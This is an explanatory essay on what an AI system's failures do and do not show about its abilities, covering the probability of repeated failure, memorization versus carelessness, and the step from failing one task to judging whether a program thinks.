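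One wrong answer rarely shows that a machine lacks an ability. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* calls it "an observation rather than a diagnosis", since the wording may have been ambiguous or the scoring software may have misread the answer. The model may also have failed by chance, because it can answer the same question differently each time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) defines capability by the probability of a correct answer within a limited amount of computing. Above one threshold, the model solves the problem reliably. Below a much lower one, success is practically impossible, and in between the results vary.

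If the probability of success is *P*, the probability of failing *n* independent attempts is (1 − *P*)ⁿ. A model that succeeds 30 percent of the time will probably fail a single attempt, but the chance that it fails 20 in a row is less than one in a thousand. If it succeeds only 5 percent of the time, it will fail all 20 about 36 percent of the time. So 20 failures are good evidence that a model lacks a moderately reliable ability, but not that it never succeeds. A rare success needn't show ability, because a program that picked tokens at random would occasionally print a correct proof.

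The pattern of failures can also help explain them. Grzankowski and colleagues describe a student who does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's. The best explanation may be that the student memorized that tutor's questions. By contrast, many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, without noticing that it was Noah, and some early language models made the same mistake. People who make this mistake can tell Moses from Noah but are careless with a familiar question. One could check whether the same is true of a model by asking it who built the Ark.

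Suppose a program gets sums wrong. Researchers separate the digits, give it examples and plenty of steps, reword the questions and let it choose answers from a list. It still does no better than chance on hundreds of new sums, although it follows equally complicated instructions for other tasks. The researchers look inside it and find nothing that keeps track of the numbers. It would then be unreasonable to insist that the program can add. Other conditions might still bring out the ability, but the researchers have tried the ones most likely to.

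Concluding that the program doesn't think would be a further step. Many people who think can't do long division, and the men with aphasia who could do it couldn't reliably tell who had killed the lion. Failing at one task counts against one ability. To count strongly against thinking of any kind, the failures would have to cover very different tasks, including some that even a limited or unusual thinker could probably manage.

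Tests of this kind work only if the system can respond. A rock and a program that can't produce output will both stay silent, however good the questions are. But someone who examined the computer might find the program using the details of a problem, correcting its own errors and reaching the answer, none of which happens in a rock. This process may or may not be thinking, but the program's silence is no evidence that it isn't.
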